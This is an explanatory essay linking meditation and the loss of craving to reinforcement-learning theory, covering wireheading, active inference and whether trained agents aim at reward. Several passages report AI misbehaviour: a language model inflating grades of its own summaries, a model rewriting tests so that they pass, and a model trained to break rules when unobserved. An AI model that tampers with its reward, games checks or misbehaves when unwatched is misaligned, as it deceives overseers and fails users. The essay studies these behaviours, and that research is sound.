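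Suppose the chess program wins half its games, scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it rewrites its goal, it will stop trying and lose every game. The three agents would value their options as follows.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because 10 is the highest value any future could have. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, though it might still rewrite its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever changes it makes to itself, its choices remain as good as before by its original standard.

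The proof assumes that the agent already chooses as well as it can. People don't, so a person judging by their present goals could have good reason to remove something that interferes with those goals. Suppose a woman now gives her health a weight of 8 and sweets a weight of 3, but when she is in front of a cake, her craving raises the weight of sweets to 9. By her present weights, she would be better off without the craving. Hyvärinen asks who wouldn't switch off their desire for sugary food if they could. If the woman did this, she would be weakening a craving to get more of what she already values.

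A realistic reward maximizer could therefore weaken its own reward-seeking when the seeking works badly, but it would keep the goal that the seeking is supposed to serve.

### Which agent does a meditator resemble?

Some Buddhist and Stoic advice sounds hedonistic in Everitt's sense. Hyvärinen suggests that people could stop evaluating their long-term success, and Epictetus tells a man whose child has died to think of the child as returned. Someone who took this advice far enough would find every outcome acceptable, much like the chess program that scores 1 whatever happens. Sotala worries about this attitude in people who respond to the harm they do with "why not".

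Other evidence points to a realistic agent. Weber made sure his daughters were settled before he let go of his attachment to them. An agent that judges the future by its present concerns would do the same, securing what it cares about before a change that might make it care less. People also often take up meditation for reasons they can state beforehand, such as being less anxious or less irritable with their children. If meditation achieves this, it has succeeded by the standard they started with.

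Almost all of Martin's participants said they would not want to go back, but this doesn't help decide the question. The chess program wouldn't switch back either, since its new utility function rates every outcome as good. A more informative test would be to describe the change in detail, including any loss of emotion or ambition, to people who haven't made it and ask whether they want it.

Many beginners probably most resemble the ignorant agent. Someone who downloads an app to sleep better is unlikely to be thinking about what they will value in ten years. The parent who told Britton that they felt nothing for their children presumably didn't intend this. Everitt and colleagues assume that agents know what each modification will do, and they don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. Meditators change gradually, through practice whose results they can only partly foresee, so the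 theorems apply to them only loosely.

### Is awakening a form of wireheading?

Sotala compared putting off the dentist to wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for tampering with the evidence or reward that comes from outside, while *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it for an agent that rewrites its reward function.

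A reward maximizer has an incentive to tamper with its reward. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a simulated grid where one tile lets the agent replace every future reward with the largest number the program can handle. Africa and Ting prove a general version. If tampering always yields 1 and honest work never yields more than, say, 0.8, an agent that maximizes the signal gains at least 0.2 by tampering now, and honest work can't make up the difference later. When they let a small language model grade its own summaries and used the grades as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the real quality score stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, the quality score was about 0.20.

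The realistic chess program won't change its goal of getting reward, but it could still alter the chessboard program to get rewards for games it hasn't won, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes removing this incentive by having the agent treat reward as evidence about what it should value and by restricting its actions.

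Advanced meditators arguably do something similar. Jhāna gives a person intense pleasure without the food, sex or friendship that normally lead to it. Hyvärinen imagines a second drug that leaves error signals in place but keeps them out of consciousness, and says watching one's own awareness works a bit like that drug. The retired doctor who felt deeply peaceful while his girlfriend saw signs of stress may be an example. His own sense of how he was doing had improved much more than his condition, just as the language model's grades had improved much more than its work.

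Awakening, as the texts describe it, differs from this. Jhāna doesn't seem to become compulsive, as pressing the lever did for the rats. A tampering agent tries to raise its signal as far as it can, but the Buddha ranks a state without any feeling above all the pleasant ones. Weber and Martin's participants also kept their jobs and ordinary preferences, so they were still responding to the world.

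What the signal was for also matters. Adjusting a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is different from disconnecting it during a fire. Hyvärinen argues that much human frustration is like the false alarm, because it concerns things that nobody can control or that people evolved to want for reasons other than their own well-being. Lowering an expectation that was too high makes a person's predictions more accurate, which is the opposite of tampering. But replays do help the brain learn, and some losses can be put right, so a person who calmly stops noticing that their marriage is failing has lost a useful warning.

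This is a problem for explanations of meditation that count frustration as negative reward. On that view, a person who pays less attention to a loss gets more reward without improving anything in the world, which is wireheading by the usual definition. An agent that aimed at reward and had found one way to adjust its reward signal should use the others too. It should spend as much time in jhāna as its body allows, but the people who are best at entering jhāna mostly don't do this.

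## Can theories built on prediction explain the change without reward?

Counting frustration as negative reward makes a calm meditator look like an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. Some neuroscientists avoid this problem with active inference, a theory that leaves out reward. In this theory, an agent predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. On this view, people who lose their craving may be predicting differently, without having given up a reward or found a new one.

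### Acting on expectations

In active inference, a person can remove a mismatch between belief and world by revising the belief (perception) or by changing the world to fit it (action). For example, someone who expects a warm room and feels a draught can conclude that the room is cold or shut the window.

Modellers write an agent's preferences as expectations too. An agent that likes warmth assigns a high probability to being warm and acts to make this true. "Expectation" has a technical meaning here, since a man lost in the snow may want to be warm without believing he will be. The model therefore needs two sets of probabilities. Q describes what the agent thinks will happen if it takes a given action, and C describes what it would like to happen.

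The agent takes the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define it as

G = D(Q ‖ C) + ambiguity

D measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, and is zero when they match. Ambiguity is how little the agent could learn about its situation from its observations. For example, turning on the light to look for lost keys reduces ambiguity, even though it doesn't move the keys. The agent therefore acts partly to get what it prefers and partly to learn, and the formula has no separate term for reward.

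Precision is the confidence given to a prediction or a signal. *Meditation and complexity* bases it on the inverse of the signal's variance, so a steady signal gets more weight than a noisy one. If a smoker expects a cigarette to be worth 10 and it turns out to be worth 2, and the expectation has a precision of 7 and the new experience a precision of 3, the updated estimate is (7 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 7.6. A learning rate of 0.3 gave the same result in the relearning account. If the two precisions were equal, the estimate would fall to 6. A theory based on prediction can therefore include relearning, with attention changing how much weight old expectations get.

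### Less prediction of the distant future

Laukkonen and Slagter (2021) propose in *From many to (n)one* that meditation gradually reduces "counterfactual temporally deep cognition", or thinking about things that are not happening now and may be far in the future. They place three styles of practice on one continuum. Focused attention keeps the mind on a single object, open monitoring observes whatever comes up, and non-dual practice drops the division between observer and observed. Each successive style gives up more deeply ingrained habits of prediction, including the prediction of a self, until only awareness remains. *Beyond the veil of duality* summarizes the middle of this progression as sensing without appraising.

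If the brain produces fewer predictions, craving could fade without anything replacing it. To long for next week's praise, for example, a person has to imagine next week, an audience and a self who receives the praise. With fewer such predictions, there is less to long for. The weaker prediction errors that Kirk and colleagues found in brain scans after mindfulness training would also fit this account, although that finding has other explanations.

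It is less clear how such a person could run a research group, as Weber did, because budgeting requires a lot of thinking about things that are not happening now. Some of Martin's participants forgot appointments, which would fit the theory, but they also used reminder lists, which would not fit because making a list requires thinking ahead.

### Letting go as a loss of confidence

In *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, Prest and Berryman (2026) describe in more detail what a meditator might do during a single session. They start from the feeling of tension that accompanies clinging. A meditator looking at an object notices a slight pressure behind the eyes and relaxes it. The object then seems less solid, and the experience becomes more pleasant.

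In this account, the brain's model of the world has levels, from abstract beliefs about oneself and other people down to edges and patches of light. Releasing tension lowers the precision of all the beliefs at one level. Pursuing preferences then becomes riskier, because the agent is less sure what its actions would lead to, and gathering information becomes more valuable, because there is more to learn.

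An uncertain agent would normally move around and investigate. But when every belief at a level is uncertain, any movement might be a step off a cliff, and meditators also have a strong habit of sitting still. The agent can then only look for information at the level below. Ordinarily this would restore its confidence, and it would go back to pursuing its preferences. The meditator instead releases tension at the lower level too, and repeats this through the jhānas until experience stops.

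Prest and Berryman find some support in experiments that show a different picture to each eye. People usually see the pictures alternate, for example a house and then a car, with brief mixtures in between. Long-term meditators see more of the mixtures, which could mean that their brains rely less on the concepts "house" and "car". But these experiments test vision, and people do not usually crave either picture.

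Prest had earlier simulated this idea in *Towards a computational phenomenology of meditative deconstruction* (2025). The simulated agent performs a face-recognition task using a three-level model. When a variable representing its mood becomes too negative, it lets go by lowering its confidence at one level. It then reacts less, uses fewer concepts and works on a shorter timescale. The simulation shows that a loss of confidence can produce these changes, but it doesn't show that meditators' brains work this way.

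Prest and Berryman also face the paradox of desire. If letting go weakens the pursuit of preferences, it should also weaken the pursuit of letting go. They answer that the high-level plan to meditate returns from time to time, and that in the later stages trained habit continues the process without the plan. On this account, Visvader's man with the tool-carrier, who faced much the same difficulty, puts down the carrier out of habit because he has practised putting things down.

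The larger problem is explaining changes that last beyond a meditation session. In this account, letting go leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but makes it too unsure to act on them. Once its confidence returns, it should want what it wanted before. That may describe someone deep in jhāna, but not Weber, who acts confidently and still doesn't long for things. *Selfing without a self* acknowledges a related problem. On the usual active inference view, someone who permanently lacked a self would function badly, whereas Buddhist awakening is supposed to end identification with a self and leave the ability to act intact. The paper proposes separating the self that controls the body from the self that a person identifies with.

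### Where the models agree

Tal, Wright and colleagues (2026) reviewed models of this kind in *Active Inference, Computational Phenomenology, and Advanced Meditation*. The models agree mainly that changes in precision drive changes in experience. Earlier models emphasize attention, which raises the precision of signals from the body or from a chosen object. In later ones, precision changes level by level. *Pure awareness, entropy, and the foundation of perception* (2026), for instance, attributes states with almost no content to a shift of precision towards the lowest levels. Models that agree on the mechanism can still differ on the order of events. Laukkonen and Slagter treat the shrinking time horizon as central, while Prest and Berryman treat it as a side effect of moving down the levels.

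The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because precision is one of the main things a modeller can adjust in this framework. Prest is also an author of the review. Tal and colleagues note that the models have neglected the processes behind emotion, informal practice and compassion, and that few address learning. These areas matter most for craving, since a lasting change in what someone wants presumably involves both emotion and learning. The ideas have nonetheless spread beyond neuroscience. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses active inference to describe a form of wisdom that AI systems might have.

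### A test with two fingers

People can't easily tickle themselves, because the brain turns down sensations that its own movements cause. According to active inference, the brain starts a movement by predicting the feeling of moving, and reflexes then make the prediction come true. But until the movement starts, the body's signals show that it is at rest. If the brain gave those signals full weight, they would contradict the prediction and the movement would never begin.

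Meditators practise attending closely to the body, which should raise the precision of bodily signals. Poublan-Couzardot, Foncelle and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation of sensory attenuation by intensive meditation practice*, therefore predicted that a retreat would make people dampen the sensation of their own touch less. They recruited 42 experienced meditators and randomly assigned 19 to be tested before, during and at least three weeks after a ten-day silent retreat with about seven hours of meditation a day. The other 23 took the same tests at the same intervals before going on a retreat.

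In each trial, a motorized lever pressed on the participant's left index finger with a force of 1 to 3.5 newtons. The participant then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right index finger. People feel their own touch less, so they usually press too hard. In a comparison condition, they pressed a sensor 25 centimetres away that controlled the lever.

| Measure | Predicted | Found |
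| --- | --- | --- |
| Error when pressing directly, before the retreat | Too hard | 0.94 newtons too hard |
| Error when pressing the distant sensor, before the retreat | No excess force | 0.40 newtons too soft |
| Excess force during the retreat | Lower than in the waiting group | No difference between groups |
| Correlation between excess force and "acting with awareness" | Negative | −0.41 |
| Correlation between excess force and hours of practice | Negative | No clear correlation |

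The task worked, but the main prediction failed. The study was likely to detect an effect only if it was fairly large, more than about 0.3 newtons, and most people changed in the same direction. The correlation with "acting with awareness" is weak support, because it was the only clear one among 16 questionnaire scores and measures of practice.

People's presses tend to drift towards the average of the forces they have felt, so they overdo weak forces more than strong ones. Poublan-Couzardot and colleagues also found, without having predicted it, that this drift grew with each session in the waiting group, but in the retreat group it grew only after the retreat. The waiting group had presumably built up a firmer expectation of the average. The researchers suggest that intensive practice may stop old expectations from becoming firmer, and compare this to the Zen idea of "beginner's mind".

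That would matter for craving, which also seems to depend on old expectations. But the direct comparison between the two groups in this condition narrowly missed statistical significance. The retreat group also took its first two tests at the retreat centre and its last in the laboratory, so the change of surroundings may have caused the drift to reappear.

Another of their explanations is that meditators may have given more weight to sensations in the finger being pressed, which would reduce the excess force, and also to their predictions about the movement, which would increase it. The two effects could then cancel out. This may be true, but a theory that can explain a decrease, an increase or no change has not yet made a prediction that could turn out wrong. As a better test, the researchers suggest having people attend to either the sensation or the movement and checking whether the force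 changes in opposite directions.

### When the two theories choose the same action

Even if active inference describes meditators well, it may not be a real alternative to reward maximization. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when the two lead to the same choices. They begin by turning rewards into preferences:

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

R(s) is the reward in situation s, and β is how strongly the agent is drawn to the most rewarding situations. An active inference agent is then certain to maximize reward under these conditions:

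- β is so large that the agent prefers only the most rewarding situations.
- The agent knows what its actions do and which situations are rewarding.
- Its beliefs about its present situation are as accurate as its observations allow.
- It plans only one step ahead, or it plans further by working out what it would do in each situation it might meet.

The last condition matters because the standard version of active inference compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose one door leads to a room where a light shows which of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and another door gives a certain reward of 0.6. An agent that must pick a button in advance expects only 0.5 from the first door, so it takes the second. An agent that plans to check the light before picking a button expects 1, so it correctly takes the first. When several plans bring equal reward, active inference also favours those that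 keep options open and produce informative observations.

The theories differ more when β is small. Suppose green tea brings a reward of 1 and black tea a reward of 0. One café always serves green tea, and another serves it three times out of four. The agent can see which tea it gets, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the mismatch D.

| Strength of preference | Preferred chance of green tea | G, always green | G, green three times in four |
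| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

A reward maximizer always goes to the first café, but an active inference agent with the weaker preference goes to the second, because the mixture there exactly matches what it prefers.

The loss of craving might be a fall in β. Someone with a low β would still rank green tea above black but would not insist on it, which sounds a lot like Weber. With β at zero, the agent would have no preferences among outcomes and might resemble Hyvärinen's agent that wants almost nothing. A fall in β would differ from the change in Prest's simulation, where the agent becomes less sure about the world. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by estimating β from people's choices before and after years of practice, in a task where everyone knows exactly what each choice brings.

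### Is it reward under another name?

The formula for C also works backwards, so we can take the logarithm of each probability in any set of preferences and call the result a reward. Da Costa and colleagues themselves point out that researchers can read preferences as rewards and rewards as preferences. A sceptic could therefore say that active inference only renames reward, and that a meditator's expecting stillness is the same as finding it rewarding.

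They reply that expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas a traditional reward function scores only situations. In the café example, the agent with the weaker preference likes the mixture better than a guarantee of either tea. No pair of fixed rewards for the two teas could produce that choice, because the average reward of a mixture can't exceed the reward of the better tea.

This is a good answer to the claim that the theories are identical, but it doesn't refute the descriptive reading in its broadest form. If we allow rewards to depend on beliefs, we can define the reward as −G, and the agent maximizes it by definition. Reinforcement learning has already moved in this direction, with programs that get extra reward for curiosity or for keeping their behaviour varied. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of taking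 the best-looking reward. But they acknowledge that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so a patient reward maximizer would explore too.

The aim reading does worse, because an active inference agent that prefers tea acts to get tea, just as the diner acted to get pizza. It aims at reward only if a modeller makes reward one of the observations it prefers. Feeling is harder to leave out of the explanation. Prest's simulated agent lets go when its mood gets too low, so relief is central to the model even though nobody calls it a reward. A defender of the pleasure reading could reasonably cite this agent as an example.

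Prediction-based theories conflict most clearly with the training reading. In active inference, an agent can learn what leads to what by counting what it observes, and it can form a habit by repeating an action, whether or not the action was rewarded. If so, people could learn to let go by letting go many times. Researchers could compare two groups that practise equally often, one with a pleasant version of the practice and the other with a neutral one. If both groups let go equally readily months later, repetition would explain the habit better than reward. If the habit lasted only in the group with the pleasant version, reward would still explain much of it.

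## Do agents trained by reward aim at reward?

Even if reward explains how people form many of their habits, they may want something other than reward. AI safety researchers debate the same question about machines, because a system that wanted reward for its own sake might force people to give it good ratings. Their arguments are also relevant to meditators who lose their cravings, since reward has presumably shaped them as much as anyone else.

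### Why reward need not become the goal

When Alex Turner finished his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he believed that agents trained this way try to maximize reward. In 2022, he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that they usually don't. He thinks reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these may have nothing to do with reward, as with the diner who wants pizza and company.

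Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing just before, such as how to recognize rubbish and pick it up. Eventually the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has made it care about that. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. Turner thinks most people avoid a life of pure stimulation for a similar reason. They have come to care about other things, such as their dogs, and don't want to become someone who would neglect them.

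Turner argues that training which favours agents that get a lot of reward doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, just as evolution favoured animals that spread their genes but didn't produce animals whose goal is to spread their genes. Training also can't distinguish between goals that always go together. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things equally.

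Some textbook algorithms provably learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the algorithm takes every option into account. If people learned this way and cocaine were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually cross the world to get it. Real learners leave most options untried, and an agent that tried everything would soon kill itself.

In Turner's test, the robot would choose between getting the reward with rubbish on the floor and getting a clean floor with no reward. A meditator could face a similar choice between a pill that gives the bliss of jhāna but doesn't change their cravings and a practice that removes the cravings without any bliss. Someone who meditates for pleasure would probably take the pill.

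Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake and regards them as the strongest remaining evidence against his view. He expects intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things.

### When reward does become the goal

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to learning methods that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, without a model of the world to plan with. Agents that plan can aim at reward explicitly. If a Go program is rewarded for winning and searches ahead for the move most likely to win, it is choosing by predicted reward. Turner also grants that AIXI, an idealized agent defined as choosing whatever brings the most expected reward, is a reward maximizer, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

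According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an agent that plans ahead generally has a goal, but that goal is usually not to maximize its reward signal. The agent judges its plans by its current desires, which past rewards have shaped. An agent aims at reward if it scores plans by how much reward they will bring, but not if it scores them by whether they will get the rubbish into the bin.

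Critics also reply that a simple learning method can produce an agent that follows reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network learns to pull the left one. When experimenters move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly corrects it. But a network that has a record of its recent rewards, and has been trained through many such switches, pulls the wrong lever a few times after the next switch and then changes over without further training.

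Such a network can come close to ideal reasoning. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them. Each failure on the lever that was good is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. The chance of a swap is 39% after three failures in a row and 72% after four, so the best policy is to change levers after the fourth.

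This network follows the reward wherever it moves, even though it can be trained with one of the simple methods covered by Turner's note. But the levers offer nothing else for it to learn to pursue, whereas the robot could have learned to pursue rubbish, bins or red objects.

Varied training may make reward a more likely goal. Turner observes that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, its maze-solving is strengthened only in mazes, while both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward. He adds that training still favours doing the tasks just as strongly. People plan, remember past rewards and do many different things, so his argument doesn't rule out that they aim at reward.

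### What counts as reward for a person?

A robot's reward is whatever number its designers send it. The equivalent in people is much less clear. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines a person's reward function as an inborn disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness count as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friends, and what they learn depends on their circumstances.

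On this definition, someone who trains away craving has probably changed their learned values and kept their inborn reward function. Gary Weber fits this in part, since he still likes warmth and pulls his hand out of a fire. But he still prefers green tea to black, which he presumably learned. Meditation seems to have weakened his craving without erasing what he had learned to like.

Butlin also discusses a theory that making progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would partly explain why people explore and play when nobody pays them. Meditators who are getting better at concentrating would receive reward even from dull sessions. That reward would end once they stopped improving, which might be why Chapin got bored with jhāna after a couple of months. The theory doesn't explain why Weber loved sitting despite having little sense of progress.

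People may not have a single reward function, or any. Butlin notes that the brain seems to use several systems for learning values, which may respond to different rewards. A meditator might then lose the cravings one system produces but keep those from another, and it would be unclear which reward they were supposed to be maximizing.

Timothy Schroeder, another philosopher, connects reward to desire more directly, arguing that desiring something consists in the brain treating it as a reward, so that it helps produce the signals the brain learns from. In *Can machines have desires?*, Juanda Tan defends a theory of this kind and argues that dispositions to act or feel in particular ways may not be fundamental to desire.

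This theory predicts that a person can lose all longing for tea and still desire it, as long as tea still affects what their brain learns. The juice experiments come closest to testing this. When the juice was new, the putamen responded about as strongly in Zen meditators as in other people, which suggests, on this theory, that they still desired it. Their weaker response to juice that arrived late could mean that they desired it less, or only that they predicted it less sharply.

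Schroeder's theory makes it almost trivial that people desire rewards, because a reward is whatever the brain treats as one. That doesn't support the view that people aim at reward itself. Someone whose brain treats tea as a reward desires tea, and needn't have any desire about reward.

A further proposal, *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), separates the reward signal from the aim altogether. It starts from the puzzle that reward has to be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to detect, but is also supposed to be what people ultimately pursue. The taste of sugar is simple enough, but few people would say that they pursue science or love for the sake of signals like that. People do pursue a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture for its own sake, but nobody is born with a detector for one.

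De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a reward signal is misleading can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion. Reflection can also directly change what people want. In one example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

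If this is right, a meditator could lose a craving by concluding that it is poor evidence of what is worth having, without needing another reward to replace it. This might also explain why people who can enter jhāna at will don't stay in it all day. They may regard the pleasure as something they produced themselves, and as weak evidence of how well their lives are going.

But knowing better often isn't enough to weaken a craving, as Ludwig and colleagues argue, and many people read the calorie count and still eat the donut. The concept of "basic value" could also fit any behaviour. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. Without an independent way to measure it, we could explain a monk's choices and an addict's equally well by saying that each pursues what his mind represents as valuable.

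### Would lost cravings grow back?

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the fable of the demon that edits an agent's desires, describes two kinds of learning in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. One updates beliefs. For example, someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda still wants the same things. The other updates desires to match an inborn reward function. People who try a new activity and find it very pleasant want to do it again, and people who become depressed may stop wanting things they no longer enjoy. Byrnes thinks both happen every second of our lives.

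This predicts that a craving will come back if its object is still rewarding. Suppose meditation has lowered a man's desire for brownies from 10 to 2, but a brownie still gives him a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.3, his desire rises to 4.4 after one brownie, 6.1 after two and 7.3 after three. A person whose pleasures are as intense as Weber's should soon crave them again.

If Weber's report is accurate, something must be suppressing his longing. His brain may have learned that grasping feels bad, and may relearn this whenever he starts to grasp. His inborn responses may have changed, which Byrnes's account doesn't lead us to expect. Or liking may no longer lead to wanting as it used to, in which case a model where reward directly produces desire is missing a step.

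Avoidance could also keep cravings from returning. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Monastic rules about food, sex and entertainment may work similarly. A monk who never tastes a brownie gives his brain no chance to learn that brownies are good. His calm might therefore depend on the monastery, which researchers could check by following monks who leave. Weber's case is more informative here because he stayed in an ordinary job.

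Byrnes also thinks that agents with long-term goals will usually resist changes to their desires. He imagines a man who is years into a nuclear disarmament project and is offered a meditation workshop that would leave him blissful and at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people are often glad their desires changed as they got older. But if he is mostly right, the people who take up intensive practice will tend to be those who have no such project, who expect to stay committed to theirs, or who want some change in themselves more than they want their project to succeed.

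Compassion works somewhat differently in Byrnes's account. The brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when they are physically present, and at other times it applies what it has learned without updating it. Byrnes says he would refuse to press a button that gave his spouse a bubble tea but destroyed a planet of happy aliens, even if nobody would ever know, because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant.

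A person who stopped wanting sweets and status should therefore still care when others suffer. This fits the Buddhist picture of arahants who teach out of compassion, although their compassion would depend on an inborn reward. But it doesn't explain the parent who told Willoughby Britton about feeling nothing for their children, so meditation must sometimes also affect these social responses or how they influence feeling.

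### Do AI models chase high scores?

It isn't obvious that AI systems have aims at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this kind of learning is sensitive to what their outputs help bring about. He argues that systems that only learn to match examples are not agents. In the PhilPeople abstract of a forthcoming chapter on desire in AI, he notes that chatbots seem to express desires, and that similar forms of learning are associated with desire in humans and animals. Today's language models learn in both ways, first by predicting text and then partly from reward.

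A model that cheats on a task doesn't necessarily want reward. Suppose a model has to make a set of tests pass, and it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. This may be a habit it formed because similar shortcuts earned reward during training. It may want the tests to pass and not care how, or it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. It may also want a high score as a means to something else. All of these models would rewrite the tests, as would a model that wants the score or the reward for its own sake, but only that last model would be aiming at reward.

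In a 2025 experiment by Africa and Ting, a language model learned to give its own poor summaries high grades. The model's aim is just as unclear in this case. Inflated grades brought more reward, so training strengthened whatever produced them. This could have happened even if the model had no notion of reward.

Honest behaviour is equally hard to interpret. A model that cared only about reward would behave honestly whenever it expected dishonesty to be caught. Byrnes argues that training could produce such a model, because one that gets away with a small violation and receives reward learns to break rules whenever nobody will notice. *Reward Function Design* calls reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. This kind of reward is the same for a model that wants to solve the problem and one that wants the score, as long as both produce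 the same answer.

Better evidence would come from separating the score from the task, as Turner's test does. Experimenters could tell a model that an honest solution will score zero and a faulty one will get full marks, then keep changing the scoring rule. A model that produced whatever scored well each time, even when this was useless to the user, would resemble the network that follows the reward from lever to lever. The experimenters would still need to rule out that the model was treating the scoring rule as an instruction.

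### Can a language model learn non-attachment?

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building four Buddhist principles into AI systems so that they hold their goals less rigidly. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning for bias and harmful subgoals, and emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others. Boundless care means trying to relieve the suffering of all beings.

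The paper describes three ways to give an AI system the four qualities. Designers could build them into the system's architecture, for example with active inference models whose beliefs stay open to revision. They could write a charter of contemplative values and train a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to the charter. Or they could reward a model whenever its written reasoning shows the qualities.

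The paper's experiments were much simpler and added contemplative instructions to a prompt. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 100 potentially harmful requests under seven conditions and also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions added to the request | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflecting on one's own assumptions first | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
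| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 0.96 standard deviations, which is large. But 40% of the grade was for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, so an answer could gain points for sounding contemplative without being any safer, especially when the same model wrote and graded it. The emptiness instructions, which told the model to hold its objectives lightly, are the closest of the four to giving up craving. Their effect was the smallest and was not statistically significant.

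Another experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-4.1 nano played 50 ten-round games in each condition. Most of the contemplative prompts made it cooperate much more, even with an opponent that always betrayed it. The reported effect is more than seven standard deviations. The two players' combined score usually rose as well.

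In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the betrayed player 0. Against an opponent that always betrays, a model that switches to cooperating raises the combined score from 2 to 5 and lowers its own from 1 to 0. The model doesn't learn from these points, so they aren't reward in the reinforcement learning sense, and its choice doesn't show an agent giving up reward. It had been prompted to treat the welfare of others as bound up with its own, and it played accordingly.

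Prompts with no contemplative content can also shift cooperation. Phelps (2025) gave three versions of GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, selfish or competitive prompts. The altruistic and cooperative ones generally produced more cooperation than a neutral prompt, and the selfish and competitive ones produced less. Without such prompting, the three models in *Nicer than Humans* tended not to betray first, but they favoured cooperation only when their opponent seldom betrayed them. A few sentences can evidently make a model much more or less cooperative than this cautious default. This shows that models readily follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about what motivates them.

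The proposal to reward contemplative reasoning would go further, because it would change the model itself. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a model might comply with a contemplative charter only superficially, and rewarding contemplative reasoning could have the same result. If Turner is right, the reward would strengthen whatever led the model to write about holding its goals lightly, which might be real flexibility about its goals or just a habit of writing in that style. To find out which, researchers could give the model a long task, make the task pointless halfway through, and see whether the model stops without being asked to reflect.

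## What evidence could count against the reward-maximizer model?

Evidence can count against the reward-maximizer model only if something limits which rewards its defenders may use. Without a limit, they can name a reward to explain anything a meditator does. If he sits in silence for a month, they can say he finds silence rewarding, and if he goes home after a day, they can say the reward was comfort.

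### From behaviour back to reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. A basic difficulty is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) describe in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The extreme case is a reward that never changes. If every event brings a reward of 0, all plans are equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Someone who meditates all day and someone who eats cake all day would both maximize this reward. We could also make any behavior optimal by writing a reward function that gives a person 1 for each thing he actually did and 0 for anything else.

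Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This excludes a constant reward, but a reward designed to fit the observed behaviour easily meets the criterion unless we also restrict what rewards can depend on.

Behaviour doesn't reveal the size of rewards either. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents, and that doubling every reward doesn't change those preferences. If meditation halved every reward, a perfect maximizer would make the same choices as before.

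Real people don't always choose the option they value most, and if meditation halved the value of every option, their choices would become more erratic. In the formula that Taylor and colleagues fitted to smokers' choices, β sets how consistently a person chooses the higher-valued option. Only the product of β and the difference in values matters, so halving the values has exactly the same effect as halving β. We therefore couldn't tell from choices alone whether a meditator gets less from every option or is just less consistent in choosing the best one.

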